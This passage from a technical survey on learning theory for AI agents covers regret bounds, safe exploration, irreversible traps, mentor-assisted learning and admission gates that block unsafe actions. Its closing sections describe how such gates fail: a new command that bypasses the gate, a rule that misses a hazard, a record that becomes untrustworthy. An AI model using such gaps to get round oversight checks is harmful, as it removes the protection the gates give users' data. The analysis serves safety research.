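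This bound assumes that feedback always reveals which choice would have been better, and it gets worse as feedback slows down. RegimeCouncil combines two simpler learners, one that tracks each fact separately and one that pools evidence across all facts. When feedback came promptly in the experiments, it beat the better of the two in all 30 test settings. With 16 facts and a delay of 96 episodes, its main version was 24.4 percentage points less accurate than the better simple learner on the questions where those two disagreed. A variant that falls back on pooled evidence was still 6.2 points ahead.

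These comparisons are between learners, so they don't measure how much a fixed policy loses. But one result shows that a fixed policy can do well if something else keeps its facts up to date. When the system refreshed its stored facts after every pass through them, the fixed policy of always using memory reached 93.0% accuracy, which Kang and colleagues consider sufficient.

### What a learner can achieve

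Suppose each night's value varies randomly between 0 and 1, with the averages given above. A simple learner tries each archive tool for 40 nights and keeps the one with the higher average. Its expected loss from the 40 nights with the worse tool is 16. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far sample averages stray from their true values, the chance of keeping the wrong tool is at most $e^{-40 \times 0.4^2}$, or about 0.17%. Over the remaining 920 nights, this risk adds less than 1 to the expected loss. The learner's expected regret is therefore below 17 on either site, whereas every fixed planner loses at least 200 on one of them.

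The number 40 depends on knowing that the tools differ by 0.4. If the gap $\Delta$ is unknown, a learner needs roughly $1/\Delta^2$ nights to detect it and loses up to $\Delta$ on each of them, for a total of about $1/\Delta$. A learner that never detects the gap loses at most $\Delta K$. The worst gap for the learner makes these two losses equal, which happens at $\Delta = 1/\sqrt{K}$, and the loss is then around $\sqrt{K}$. Good learners achieve this order of regret without knowing the gap.

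Learners can't do much better in general. Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that the regret of any learner that does well on every problem must grow at least logarithmically. Over all problems with $N$ options, the worst-case regret is at least of order $\sqrt{NK}$, as *Differential Privacy for Multi-armed Bandits* (2019) sets out.

Prior knowledge can lower these limits. *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits* (2013) gives a learner whose total regret stays below a constant forever if it knows the value of the best option and a lower bound on that option's lead over the others. Knowing only the lead isn't enough. The storage agent's designers could have both facts, since they know that the better tool is worth 0.6 and the other 0.2. But these facts don't help a fixed planner, because the two-site proof holds even when the planner knows all the values but not which kind of site it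 is on.

For whole episodes, Kim and colleagues give a bound for a learner that chooses among policies, each of which decides what to do within an episode. Every episode starts from the same reset state. The learner uses a standard method called exponential weights:

1. Give each policy a starting weight.
2. Pick a policy at random in proportion to the weights, and run it for the whole episode.
3. Find out what every policy would have lost in that episode, including those that didn't run.
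4. Multiply each policy's weight by $e^{-\eta \times \text{loss}}$, where $\eta$ controls how fast the learner adapts, and repeat from step 2.

With $H$ steps per episode, a loss of at most 1 per step and the right $\eta$, the expected regret against a fixed policy is at most

$$H\sqrt{KC/2}.$$

$C$ measures how unlikely the reference policy was under the starting weights. It equals $\log N$ for $N$ equally weighted policies. If each night is one step and the two policies are "always A" and "always B", the bound for 1,000 nights is just under 19.

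Step 3 is the demanding part because the storage agent would have to run both tools every night, perhaps on a copy of the disk. A learner that sees only the results of its own actions can still have sublinear regret. Kim and colleagues prove a rate of order $K^{2/3}$ for a version that keeps each choice for a block of rounds, provided old choices stop affecting losses after a limited time.

Without such a condition, learners lose their guarantee too. If a choice can have permanent effects, for every learner there is an environment in which its expected policy regret is at least $(T-1)/2$ over $T$ rounds. The learner must make its first choice before it has any evidence, and a wrong choice can be final. The advantage of learning in the archive example therefore depends on both tools being recoverable.

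### Learning within an episode and then resetting

Many agents adapt during a task and forget everything afterwards. Suppose each night's work is split into ten equal batches of files, so using the worse tool loses 0.04 per batch, and one batch is enough to show which tool suits the site. A planner that adapts within the night uses the right tool for the last nine batches.

In the first batch each night, though, the planner has no information about the site, so the two-site argument applies to that batch alone. The planner loses at least 0.02 a night on one of the sites, or 20 after 1,000 nights. This is a tenth of what a planner with no adaptation loses, but it still grows linearly with the number of nights. A planner that stored what it found would lose at most 0.04 in total, all on the first night. When the evidence is noisy, the resetting planner needs more batches to identify the site,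 and it incurs the resulting losses every night.

Resetting adds no regret if the planner can easily recover the information it lost. If a read-only query reveals the storage hardware, the planner can run the query at the start of every night and never choose the wrong tool. The regret from resetting therefore depends on how easily the planner can get the information again. It may be small for a coding agent that can reread a repository in a few seconds, but it is much larger for an agent whose only evidence is a customer complaint that arrives a week later.

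A fixed system can also achieve sublinear regret by using more computation. *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) analyses a system in which several LLM agents classify a case as safe or unsafe, or send it to a human. One version samples each agent $n$ times and takes a majority vote. If $n$ is constant, some chance of error remains in every case, so regret grows linearly. For regret to be sublinear over $T$ cases, $n$ has to grow in proportion to $\ln T/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between the best option and the next best. The designer therefore has to know $\Delta$ in advance, and the system has to draw the extra samples in every case. An adaptive version that learns across cases doesn't require the designer to know $\Delta$.

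*Trivium* (Chang, 2026) reports experimental data on resetting, though they are easy to misread. The experiment simulates a stream of 500 episodes with three variables. A hidden cause $C$ affects both $X$ and $Y$, and the agent has to work out whether $X$ also affects $Y$ directly, which it does only in episodes 150–299. Some controllers can run experiments by setting $X$ and observing $Y$, while others see only outcomes.

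| Controller | Runs experiments | Keeps memory across episodes | Episodes with a wrong causal model, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivium | Yes | Yes | 7.8 |
| Version that resets | Yes | No | 2.5 |
| Outcome-only | No | No | 500 |
| Outcome-only with memory | No | Yes | 500 |

The original version of the paper called quantities like these "temporal regret" and claimed that the measured totals grew logarithmically. In the corrected version, Chang withdraws that claim and explains that the quantities aren't regret in the standard sense because they involve no comparison with a reference policy. The software kept the beliefs used in the old score between 0.01 and 0.99, so even a correct belief added 0.01 in every episode, and part of the growth was an artefact. A single run length of 500 episodes also couldn't have established a growth rate. The theoretical bounds remain, under explicit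 assumptions about how informative the experiments are.

The corrected counts don't show that memory helps. The resetting version had fewer errors than Trivium, but it also ran more experiments per episode, so the comparison can't separate the effect of memory from the effect of extra experiments. In a separate test, Trivium needed 23.8 episodes to settle on a model when it had one-eighth of its normal experiment budget, and 1 episode when it had four times the normal budget. An agent that can run enough experiments in each episode can probably work out the causal structure from scratch, but it has to repeat the experiments every time.

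The table does show that memory is useless if the stored outcomes can't distinguish the possibilities. The outcome-only controllers had the wrong model in every episode, with or without memory. The same would be true of the storage agent if it never found out how much space each tool had freed. Chang didn't measure how much value an agent would lose in practice by using the wrong model.

*Epistemic Regret Minimization*, a related paper by Chang and Geng (2026), defines epistemic regret as the KL divergence between the effects that an agent's causal model predicts for its interventions and the effects the agent observes. An agent can get every answer right and still have positive epistemic regret, because its reasoning may be wrong in a way that hasn't yet affected its answers. The paper proves that rewards based only on outcomes can't rule out a false causal link that fits the observed data,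 and reports that feedback on causal reasoning did 38 times better in simulation. That simulation has the same name as the one in Trivium, and 38 is also the ratio between the two old Trivium scores (333.33 and 8.82) that Chang has since reinterpreted. Both results may come from the same data, so the 38-fold gap deserves little weight.

Their tests with real LLMs measured adaptation within one episode. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly and gave it a plain notice of the error or a critique of its causal reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo corrected 31.4% of its errors with the plain notice and 90.5% with the critique. Several other models corrected about 90% with the plain notice, and the critique added little. So better feedback within an episode can make up for some of what a resetting agent forgets, but someone has to supply that feedback every time.

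### Fixed planners with no regret

The most obvious exception to the lower bounds is a fixed planner that is already optimal. If an engineer tests both archive tools on a site and sets the planner to always use the better one, the planner's regret on that site is zero. A learner would do slightly worse because it spends some nights trying the other tool.

A fixed planner can also have no regret if it sees everything that matters. If the hardware type appears in the prompt, the rule "use A on this type and B on that one" is fixed and optimal. Much of an LLM's usefulness comes from rules of this kind, which it learned in training and applies to the information in its context. A fixed planner's loss in practice therefore depends on how often important differences between sites or users are hidden from it. The proofs don't establish how often that happens, and the frequency probably varies a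 great deal between applications.

Both exceptions can stop holding when the environment changes. A new version of tool A might be slower on the hardware where it used to be better. The planner that was optimal last month would then lose value every night until someone changed it.

### Regret that comes from the gate

Some regret does not depend on whether the planner learns. On a site with good backups but no record of them, the gate blocks deletion, which is worth 1.0, so the planner archives instead, which is worth 0.6. The agent's regret is 0.4 a night against the best plan that is actually safe, but zero against the best plan that the gate admits.

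A learning planner behind the same gate also loses 0.4 a night. After a few weeks it might learn that this site always has backups, but the gate would still reject its proposals to delete. The totals after 1,000 nights are as follows.

| Situation | Reference policy | Fixed planner | Learning planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two archive tools, on the worse of the two sites | The better tool | At least 200 | Less than 17 |
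| Backups exist but no record does | Best safe plan (delete) | 400 | 400 |
| Backups exist but no record does | Best admitted plan (archive) | 0 | 0 |

Kim and colleagues split an agent's total excess loss into three parts: the loss from choosing badly among the available options, the loss from having a restricted set of options, and the effect, good or bad, of the history its own choices created. The whole loss comes from bad choices in the archive example and from the restriction in the backup example. Learning to choose better reduces only the first part, while the loss from a restriction can grow linearly indefinitely.

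In one of their experiments, this split changes which learner looks better. A system built on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, had to turn questions into database queries. One learner could choose among 6 prompts, and another among 24 combinations of prompts and fine-tuned weights. The learner with only prompts had lower regret against its own best option, but it failed on more questions because that option was weaker. Low regret against the best admitted plan can mislead in the same way if the gate blocks most of the good plans.

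The remedy for the backup site is a more permissive gate, one that lets through more of the safe plans. Someone could create a proper backup record, which would leave the gate's rule unchanged, or the gate could change its rule based on evidence from earlier nights, which would put its safety guarantee at risk.

### Improvement bounds

Regret compares an agent with a reference policy over its whole history. An improvement bound compares a later policy with an earlier one. The most common form is

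$$\Pr\left[\,V(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge V(\pi_{\text{old}}) - \zeta\,\right] \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $\zeta$ is a small tolerance and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure. Researchers call this safe policy improvement. "Safe" here means only that the policy's value is unlikely to fall, so a policy can satisfy the bound and still violate a safety property.

An influential 2015 method by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh splits the old policy's records into two sets. It uses one to find a promising new policy and the other to compute a lower confidence bound on that policy's value. If the bound is above a required level, the system adopts the new policy. Otherwise the method reports no solution, and the system keeps the old policy. A more fine-grained 2019 method by Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes copies the old policy in any situation where the records contain too few examples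 of an action, and looks for improvements only where there is enough data.

A fixed planner trivially satisfies "never worse". Since $\pi_{\text{new}} = \pi_{\text{old}}$, the two values are equal, and the bound holds with $\zeta = 0$ and $\delta = 0$, a certainty no learner can match. For the same reason, a fixed planner can't satisfy any bound that requires a gain. The "never worse" guarantee compares both policies in the same environment, so it gives no protection if the environment changes and the fixed policy starts to perform badly.

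The amount of data a learner needs to prove a gain depends heavily on the size of the gain. Suppose the storage agent has used the worse tool for years and knows that it is worth 0.2 a night. It then tries the other tool, whose nightly value also lies between 0 and 1. If the new tool averages 0.6, Hoeffding's inequality can show with 95% confidence that it is better after about 10 nights. If the true gain were 0.01 instead of 0.4, the same test would take about 15,000 nights, or 41 years. A strict improvement test will therefore reject many real but small improvements.

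The learner also needs data on the actions it might switch to. A planner that always uses tool A collects data only about A, and neither the 2015 method nor the 2019 one could justify a switch to B from that data. Someone has to try B first, at least occasionally. Trying B is harmless when the effects of both tools can be undone, but not when the untried action is deleting files.

A higher average can also hide losses on particular tasks. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) addresses this for agents that update their harness, the program around the LLM, and accept each update only if it passes certain tests. It bounds the sum of all absolute changes in reward on individual tasks, so gains can't cancel out losses. For one version of the tests, that sum is at most the net gain from the first agent to the last, plus an allowance for each accepted update. The allowances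 depend on the test thresholds and the evaluation error.

If the net gain and the allowances are both small, the updates can't have made the agent much worse at many tasks while making it better at others. But the allowances add up, so the guarantee weakens with every accepted update. An agent that accepts no updates has a total change of zero. The result assumes that users keep bringing the same mix of tasks.

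### High regret with perfect safety

Regret measures how much value an agent loses, while a safety property depends on whether a bad prefix ever occurs. A bound on one doesn't imply a bound on the other. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, for example, has one theorem for sublinear regret against the best mentor and another for safety. Under the safety theorem, the agent's own optimising policy won't trigger any given low-complexity event until a mentor has done so.

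An agent can have very low regret and still be unsafe. Suppose a learner without a gate tries deletion once on a site with no backups, violating the backup rule and permanently losing a day's files. It scores 0 that night instead of the 0.6 it would have got by archiving. New files arrive the next day, and the agent archives correctly from then on. Its regret after 1,000 nights is 0.6, which is excellent by the standards of learning theory.

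Suppose a fixed planner always uses tool A on a site where tool B is better, and a gate enforces the backup rule. The planner's regret is 400 after 1,000 nights and keeps growing for as long as it runs. Under the assumptions of the induction proof, it still never deletes a file without a trusted record. Low value could become a safety problem if the specification also required the agent to keep the disk from filling up, but the backup rule does not require this.

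## What an agent must know before it can learn safely

The learner that deleted a day's files had a regret of only 0.6 after 1,000 nights, but it discovered by deleting them that the site had no backups. There are some dangers that no learner, however good, can discover without losing something, so learning can't keep an agent safe from the first episode onward.

### The two-environment trap argument

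The argument has two premises:

- Two environments can look exactly alike until the agent takes a particular action.
- In one of them, that action leads to a trap, which is a state from which the agent can't recover, whatever it does next.

So a learner cannot find out by trial which of the two environments it is in and still be safe in both. It has to take the action to find out, and because it cannot tell the environments apart beforehand, it would also do so in the one where the action is unsafe.

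*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example. In one environment, action $a$ earns a reward of 1 every round, and action $b$ leads to a state that earns 0 forever. In the other, the two actions are swapped. Whichever action the agent tries first, it leads to zero reward forever in one of the environments. The environments of Kim and colleagues have the same structure, in that a wrong first choice cannot be undone.

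The storage agent is better off because it knows that one of its actions, archiving, is safe. Suppose it has no backup record and no gate. Archiving works the same way whether or not the site has backups, so the agent could archive for a thousand nights without learning whether backups exist. It could find out only by deleting files, and if the site has no backups, those files can't be recovered.

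Let $q$ be the probability that a given learner deletes at least once in the first $K$ nights. Up to the first deletion, the two kinds of site produce the same observations, so $q$ is the same on both. On a site without backups, the learner destroys files with probability $q$. On a site with backups, it archives on all $K$ nights with probability $1-q$ and loses 0.4 on each of them. Its expected regret there is at least

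$$0.4\,K\,(1-q).$$

Over 1,000 nights, a learner that keeps the risk of destroying files to 1% therefore has a regret of at least 396 on a site with backups, compared with 400 for an agent that always archives. A better algorithm or a larger model can't improve this trade-off.

Real agents may know more than this. If an agent knows that 999 sites in 1,000 have backups, deleting is a good choice on average. But someone had to collect that statistic, and the one site without a backup still loses its files. A read-only query to the backup system would help more, because the agent could then tell the two kinds of site apart and the first premise would no longer hold. In both cases, the agent avoids the problem by using information that didn't come from trying deletion.

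*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls a similar example the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untried action might lead to paradise or disaster, so the agent can neither ignore it nor risk trying it. Researchers have avoided the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from every error, giving it prior knowledge, or letting it ask for help.

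### Counting violations when every episode starts afresh

Most learning theory makes the first of these assumptions. If the environment resets after each episode, a mistake can ruin at most one episode. The assumption is reasonable for a game or a simulator, but Kosoy points out that it is unacceptable for a spaceship or surgery, unless a simulation captures everything that matters about the physical world.

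Even with resets, an agent can't learn unknown safety constraints without breaking them. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) study agents that must keep certain safety scores high enough while maximising reward. Policy $\pi$ satisfies constraint $i$ if its expected total score over an episode, $V_i^{\pi}$, is at least a threshold $c_i$. The learner starts without knowing how its actions affect the environment or the scores, so without further assumptions, it can't know that an action is unsafe before trying it.

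If some violations are unavoidable, one can still try to limit how many there are. Reward regret doesn't measure this, so the theory uses a separate regret for constraints, in a weak and a strong form:

$$\text{weak} = \max_i \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(c_i - V_i^{\pi_k}\right), \qquad \text{strong} = \max_i \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[c_i - V_i^{\pi_k}\right]_+ .$$

Here $[x]_+$ means $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a policy misses its threshold by 0.5 in every odd episode and beats it by 0.5 in every even one. After 10,000 episodes, its weak regret is 0 and its strong regret is 2,500. The strong form is the relevant one for safety because extra caution in one episode does not undo harm done in another.

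This kind of alternation happens in practice. Primal-dual methods, the most popular algorithms for these problems, raise the penalty when a constraint is violated and lower it when the constraint holds. In simulations of a small random problem, Müller and colleagues found that the standard version alternated between violating and satisfying the constraint for as long as they ran it. Their version damps these oscillations, and they prove that its strong regret is sublinear.

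A sublinear bound on strong regret still allows many violations. If the bound is $K^{\alpha}$, at most about $K^{\alpha}/\varepsilon$ episodes can violate a constraint by $\varepsilon$ or more. Some methods based on linear programming achieve a bound of order $\sqrt{K}$, which is 100 for 10,000 episodes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that allows 100 violations of size 1, or 1,000 of size 0.1. Over a million episodes, it allows 1,000 violations of size 1, although the share of episodes with such violations falls from 1% to 0.1%. Müller and colleagues prove a much looser bound for their own method, of order $K^{0.93}$, or about 5,200 for 10,000 episodes. They consider this bound pessimistic because the method did better in simulation with hand-picked settings.

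Whether 100 violations are acceptable depends on how much harm each one does. A delivery robot that is slightly too loud 100 times while it learns does far less harm than a storage agent that destroys 100 sites' files.

In *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) count violations at every step, so a cautious step can't make up for a dangerous one in the same episode. Each action has an unknown average cost, and the limit on that cost is $\tau$. An action is safe if its cost is at most $\tau$ and every state it might lead to has a safe action. An action within the cost limit is therefore unsafe if it might lead to a state with no safe action.

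Their algorithm needs very little safety knowledge. A safe policy has to exist from the starting state, but the agent doesn't have to know what it is. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per episode and $K$ episodes, the total excess cost is, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

$$H\sqrt{SAK} + S^2AH^2.$$

If every action over the limit exceeds it by at least some fixed amount, the total grows only polylogarithmically with $K$. That is far slower than $\sqrt{K}$, but the total is still not zero.

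The algorithm treats each action as potentially safe until the data rule it out, whereas the storage agent's gate treats deletion as unsafe until a trusted record shows that it is safe. Zuo and colleagues prove that, on a simple family of problems, any reliable method of ruling out an unsafe action has to take it on the order of $1/\text{gap}^2$ times, where the gap is the action's excess cost. For a gap of 0.1, this is about 100 times. An action that has a low cost itself but leads to a dead end once in 1,000 tries is even harder to rule out, because the agent has to take it about 1,000 times to see the dead end once.

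### Exploration without resets

Without resets, an agent that explores like this eventually falls into a trap. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that even an agent that aims only for asymptotic optimality ends up destroyed or incapacitated. That aim is much weaker than low regret, which compares the agent with a policy that has made no mistakes from the start.

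That aim is asymptotic optimality. In its strong form, it requires that in every computable environment $\nu$, with probability 1,

$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

$V^*_\nu(h_{<t})$ is the value of the best policy that continues from the agent's own history $h_{<t}$. An agent in a trap therefore satisfies the requirement, as the storage agent does once its disk is wiped.

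The theorem assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", a course of action that brings almost maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, for any event, an asymptotically optimal agent with probability 1 either causes the event or permanently loses any recurring opportunity to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation.

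The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose the agent tries some behavior only finitely often in a situation that keeps recurring. There is another computable environment that matches everything the agent has seen, but in which one more try would bring maximal reward forever. The agent has to do well there too, so it must try again. By repeating the argument, they show that it tries every computable behavior infinitely often.
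2. If destruction stays within reach, some behavior destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$ each time. The chance of surviving $n$ tries is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it falls below 1% after 459 tries.

Sublinear regret is a stronger requirement than asymptotic optimality, so aiming for it does not avoid the dangers of exploration. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He sensibly never tried, so he could never find out.

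This result implies less about practical agents than its title suggests. It holds in the limit of infinite time and doesn't estimate when the disaster will happen. It also applies only to agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance. An agent that already knows enough about gravity has no reason to jump. AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward under a very broad prior, may stop exploring once it judges that exploring further isn't worth the risk. It isn't asymptotically optimal, and Cohen and colleagues consider its caution reasonable given their result.

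### A known safe fallback

Prior knowledge can take the form of a policy that is safe but not very good. The algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* starts with such a fallback policy and tries to improve on it. It also learns a model of the environment that includes an estimate of its own uncertainty. Before each action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, it checks whether

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q(s_t, a_t) < d.$$

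Here $c_{<t}$ is the cost so far in the episode and $d$ is the cost budget. $Q$ is a deliberately high estimate of the cost of taking $a_t$ and following the fallback policy from then on, and $\gamma$ discounts later costs. If the inequality holds, the agent takes $a_t$. Otherwise the fallback policy chooses the action. The check works like an admission gate that can substitute actions, except that its cost estimates change as the agent learns. They are highest where the agent has little data. As data accumulate, the estimates fall and the fallback takes over less often.

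By the main theorem, with probability at least $1-\delta$, expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, and reward regret after $N$ episodes is at most of order $\sqrt{N}$ times a factor that measures how hard the environment is to learn.

The price is a long list of things that someone has to know in advance. The fallback must satisfy the constraint under every model of the environment that is plausible at the start. The designer must also know how sharply the environment's responses, rewards and costs can change between similar situations, the learned model must judge its own uncertainty correctly, and the agent must reset after each episode. (An earlier method by Wachi and colleagues instead assumed an emergency stop that works in any state, much as Ray assumes that blocking has no side effects.)

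The proof also assumes the fallback is random, drawing its actions from a bell curve that covers the whole permitted range. The fallback therefore has some chance of trying actions close to any permitted one, but its expected cost must still stay within the budget. This is reasonable for a car that sometimes steers a little more sharply than usual, but it doesn't fit the storage agent, whose fallback is to archive every time. If that fallback occasionally deleted files, it would break the backup rule.

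The experiments are encouraging for problems of the first kind. In five simulated tasks, the fallback came from a version of the environment with different dynamics, and the algorithm stayed within its cost limits throughout training. On a real remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tires, it ended with about twice the fallback's reward and again stayed within the limit. These runs used neural networks to estimate uncertainty, so they are evidence that the method works when the theorem's assumptions hold only roughly. The limit applies to average cost, so a policy can meet it and still have a small chance of a very bad crash.

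### A mentor to ask

An agent can also get its safety knowledge during the run, from a mentor who can take over or show what to do. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves all exploration to a mentor. They prove that it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of handing over control goes to zero, but they give no rates. Three other schemes do, over $T$ steps:

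| Scheme | Order of regret | Compared with | Calls on the mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | $T^{3/4}$ | Best policy | Order $T^{1/4}$ |
| Plaut and colleagues | $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ | The mentor | Order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ |
| *Golden Handcuffs* | $T^{2/3+\epsilon}$ | Best mentor | A constant number for safety, plus order $T^{2/3}\log T$ for exploration |

For Kosoy, $T$ stands for the planning horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$. In the second row, $n$ is the number of dimensions that describe a state, and the table leaves out logarithmic factors. In the third, $\epsilon$ is any positive number. The definition of "safe" differs across the three schemes, so the rates alone don't show which is best.

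In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's habits. From time to time it picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list. If not, it lets the advisor act and learns from the choice. It drops hypotheses that become too improbable.

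An action counts as safe if it doesn't reduce the long-run average reward that the agent can still achieve. Losing one day's files is therefore safe, because the agent can do just as well from the next day on. It would be a trap if the customer ended the contract for good after any loss. The advisor must take only safe actions, and must take an optimal one with probability above some fixed minimum.

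The storage agent then has two hypotheses: the site has backups, or it doesn't. If it doesn't, the advisor never deletes, so whenever the agent would otherwise delete files, it asks the advisor to act instead. If the advisor deletes them, the site must have backups, and the agent can delete on its own from then on. Suppose the advisor deletes 10% of the time on sites with backups, and the agent starts with even odds. After 44 requests without a deletion, the odds that the site has backups are below 1 in 100.

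All of this depends on the advisor knowing whether backups exist. An advisor who didn't know could stay safe only by never deleting, which would be suboptimal on sites with backups. The guarantee also requires the list of hypotheses to include the true one. Even then, it holds only with high probability, because the agent might drop the true hypothesis by mistake.

A real agent rarely sees the same state twice, so a finite list of states is unrealistic. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states and assume that the agent can transfer what it learns between similar ones. In their method, an ordinary learning algorithm predicts what the mentor would do. The agent acts on the prediction if the mentor has already taken the same action in a sufficiently similar state, and otherwise asks the mentor.

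Here safety means avoiding catastrophe almost as reliably as the mentor. Over the whole run, the agent's expected excess risk is of order $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, up to logarithms, so it goes to zero as the run length $T$ grows. If the mentor causes a catastrophe in 5% of runs, the theorem doesn't guarantee a lower rate for the agent.

The bounds weaken sharply as the number of dimensions grows. Over 10,000 steps, the leading term in the bound on questions is 1,000 with one dimension and about 6,600 with ten. With ten dimensions, halving the leading term for excess risk also takes a run about 4 million times as long. These are worst-case bounds, and a real agent might need far less help. Even so, it's hard to see how they could give a useful guarantee for an agent whose state is a long text conversation, unless a few features capture everything relevant to safety.

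The agent also gets much of its safety knowledge from the assumption about similar states. If a mentor's action is safe in one state, it must be nearly as safe in any state that the agent considers close. The assumption would fail if two sites had the same description but only one had backups, unless the agent's measure of similarity reflected the difference. Plaut and colleagues cite an earlier result that without such an assumption, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even with a mentor.

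The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* is averse to novelty because its prior allows for rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is large, even though true rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and, as far as it knows, a great deal to lose. A mentor takes over when the agent's expected value falls to $-1$ or below. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from their actions.

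The paper defines safety in terms of events that a computer program can recognise from the agent's history. Let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises event $E$. If

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

for a certain constant $C$, the agent's own policy never causes $E$ before a mentor has done so. This covers dangers that nobody thought to list, provided that they are simple enough to describe and that the mentors avoid them. But each extra bit doubles the $L$ required, and the bound on safety handovers is proportional to $L$. An event that takes 20 more bits to describe therefore raises that bound about a million times.

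The exploratory handovers also take a long time to become rare. Under the theorem's schedule with a discount factor of 0.9, mentors would still choose about two in five actions around step 10,000 and about one in thirty around step one billion.

The regret bound compares the agent with the best mentor starting from the agent's current position, so it isn't a bound on policy regret. Only the safety theorem protects against traps. The agent also can't tell good novelty from bad, and may hand control to a mentor just when it could have achieved something that no mentor can. The agent isn't computable, so any real version would be an approximation to which the proofs don't directly apply.

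### Where the safety knowledge comes from

A defender of learning could reply that these results refute the trap argument. The fallback method and the mentor schemes have proofs of both safety and sublinear regret in environments where a mistake can be serious. They can also need little outside knowledge. Kosoy notes that for any task a person can do, someone already has that knowledge. A mentor in the *Golden Handcuffs* scheme only has to know one safe action at each point, which is easier than recognising every dangerous one. With this help, the agent can learn to act almost entirely alone and, in some schemes, to do better than its mentor.

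The reply is right about what learning can achieve. A fixed planner that asked the same advisor about every deletion would always need help, whereas Kosoy's agent needs less and less. But the schemes don't refute the argument, because each drops one of its premises. An advisor who knows about the backups lets the agent tell the two kinds of site apart. The advisor provides the safety, and the agent learns when it can act without advice. Zuo and colleagues' algorithm starts without a known safe policy or a mentor, and it commits violations as a result.

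The outside knowledge may itself have been learned. An LLM that refuses to delete files without a backup probably learned this from text by people who had lost files, and a fallback policy may come from a simulator in which crashes do no harm. The trap argument allows this, as long as the learning happened elsewhere, before the agent was deployed.

A fixed gate depends on outside knowledge too. Someone had to write the backup rule and keep a trustworthy record, so a learner and a fixed planner are equally well placed on the first night. The two respond differently if that knowledge is wrong. Suppose Kosoy's advisor misreads a label and deletes the files on a site without backups, and nobody notices the loss. The agent takes the deletion as proof that backups exist and deletes files every night from then on without asking. A gate would prevent those later deletions because it would still require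 a record.

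## Gates that are revised from experience

A fixed gate keeps its rule after a misleading event, which helps only while the rule still suits the site. When the site changes, the gate may start letting harmful plans through.

### How a fixed gate goes out of date

Suppose an update to the storage software adds a "compact" command, which merges old files into a summary and discards the originals. If the agent can run this command without going through the gate, the induction proof fails because the gate no longer checks every action. If the command does go through the gate but the backup rule covers only deletion, the gate won't detect the bad prefix. In both cases, a site without backups loses the original files when the agent runs the command.

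A change in the data breaks the assumption that the gate reads the relevant facts correctly. For example, the backup service might switch to writing its record when a backup begins instead of when it finishes, so a failed backup would also leave a record. The gate would be unchanged, but one of the facts it relies on would sometimes be false. A gate that relies on a classifier has a similar problem, because the error rate that engineers measured on past cases may not hold when new cases look different.

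A hazard missing from the specification can cause harm without violating any assumption of the proof. Suppose a court orders the company to keep its original files about a dispute. The gate still enforces the backup rule, and its logs show no violations while the agent deletes the evidence. Someone outside the system has to notice the harm and add the missing rule. In *LiSA*, Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) argue that such gaps are hard to avoid because what an agent is allowed to do depends on local rules and user expectations that nobody can fully list in advance.

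An engineer can revise the gate by hand after each incident. Researchers have also proposed automatic methods, which differ a lot in what they can guarantee.

### Moving a threshold after every error

The simplest automatic revision changes a single number. Gibbs and Candès introduced it in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), where the number is the error level of a predictor that gives a set of possible answers. A lower error level produces larger sets, which are more likely to contain the true answer.

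Suppose the storage gate has no backup record and uses such a predictor to judge whether the site has backups. It allows a deletion only if "backed up" is the only answer in the predictor's set. The predictor makes an error on any night when its set leaves out the true answer. Every deletion that destroys files therefore happens on a night with an error, so a limit on errors also limits those deletions.

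After each night $t$, the gate updates its error level $\alpha_t$ by

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target error rate, $\gamma$ is the step size, and $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, an error lowers the level by 0.009 and makes the gate stricter. A correct night raises it by 0.001.

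For any sequence of nights, even one that an adversary chooses, the average error over $T$ nights satisfies

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha\right| \;\le\; \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma\,T}.$$

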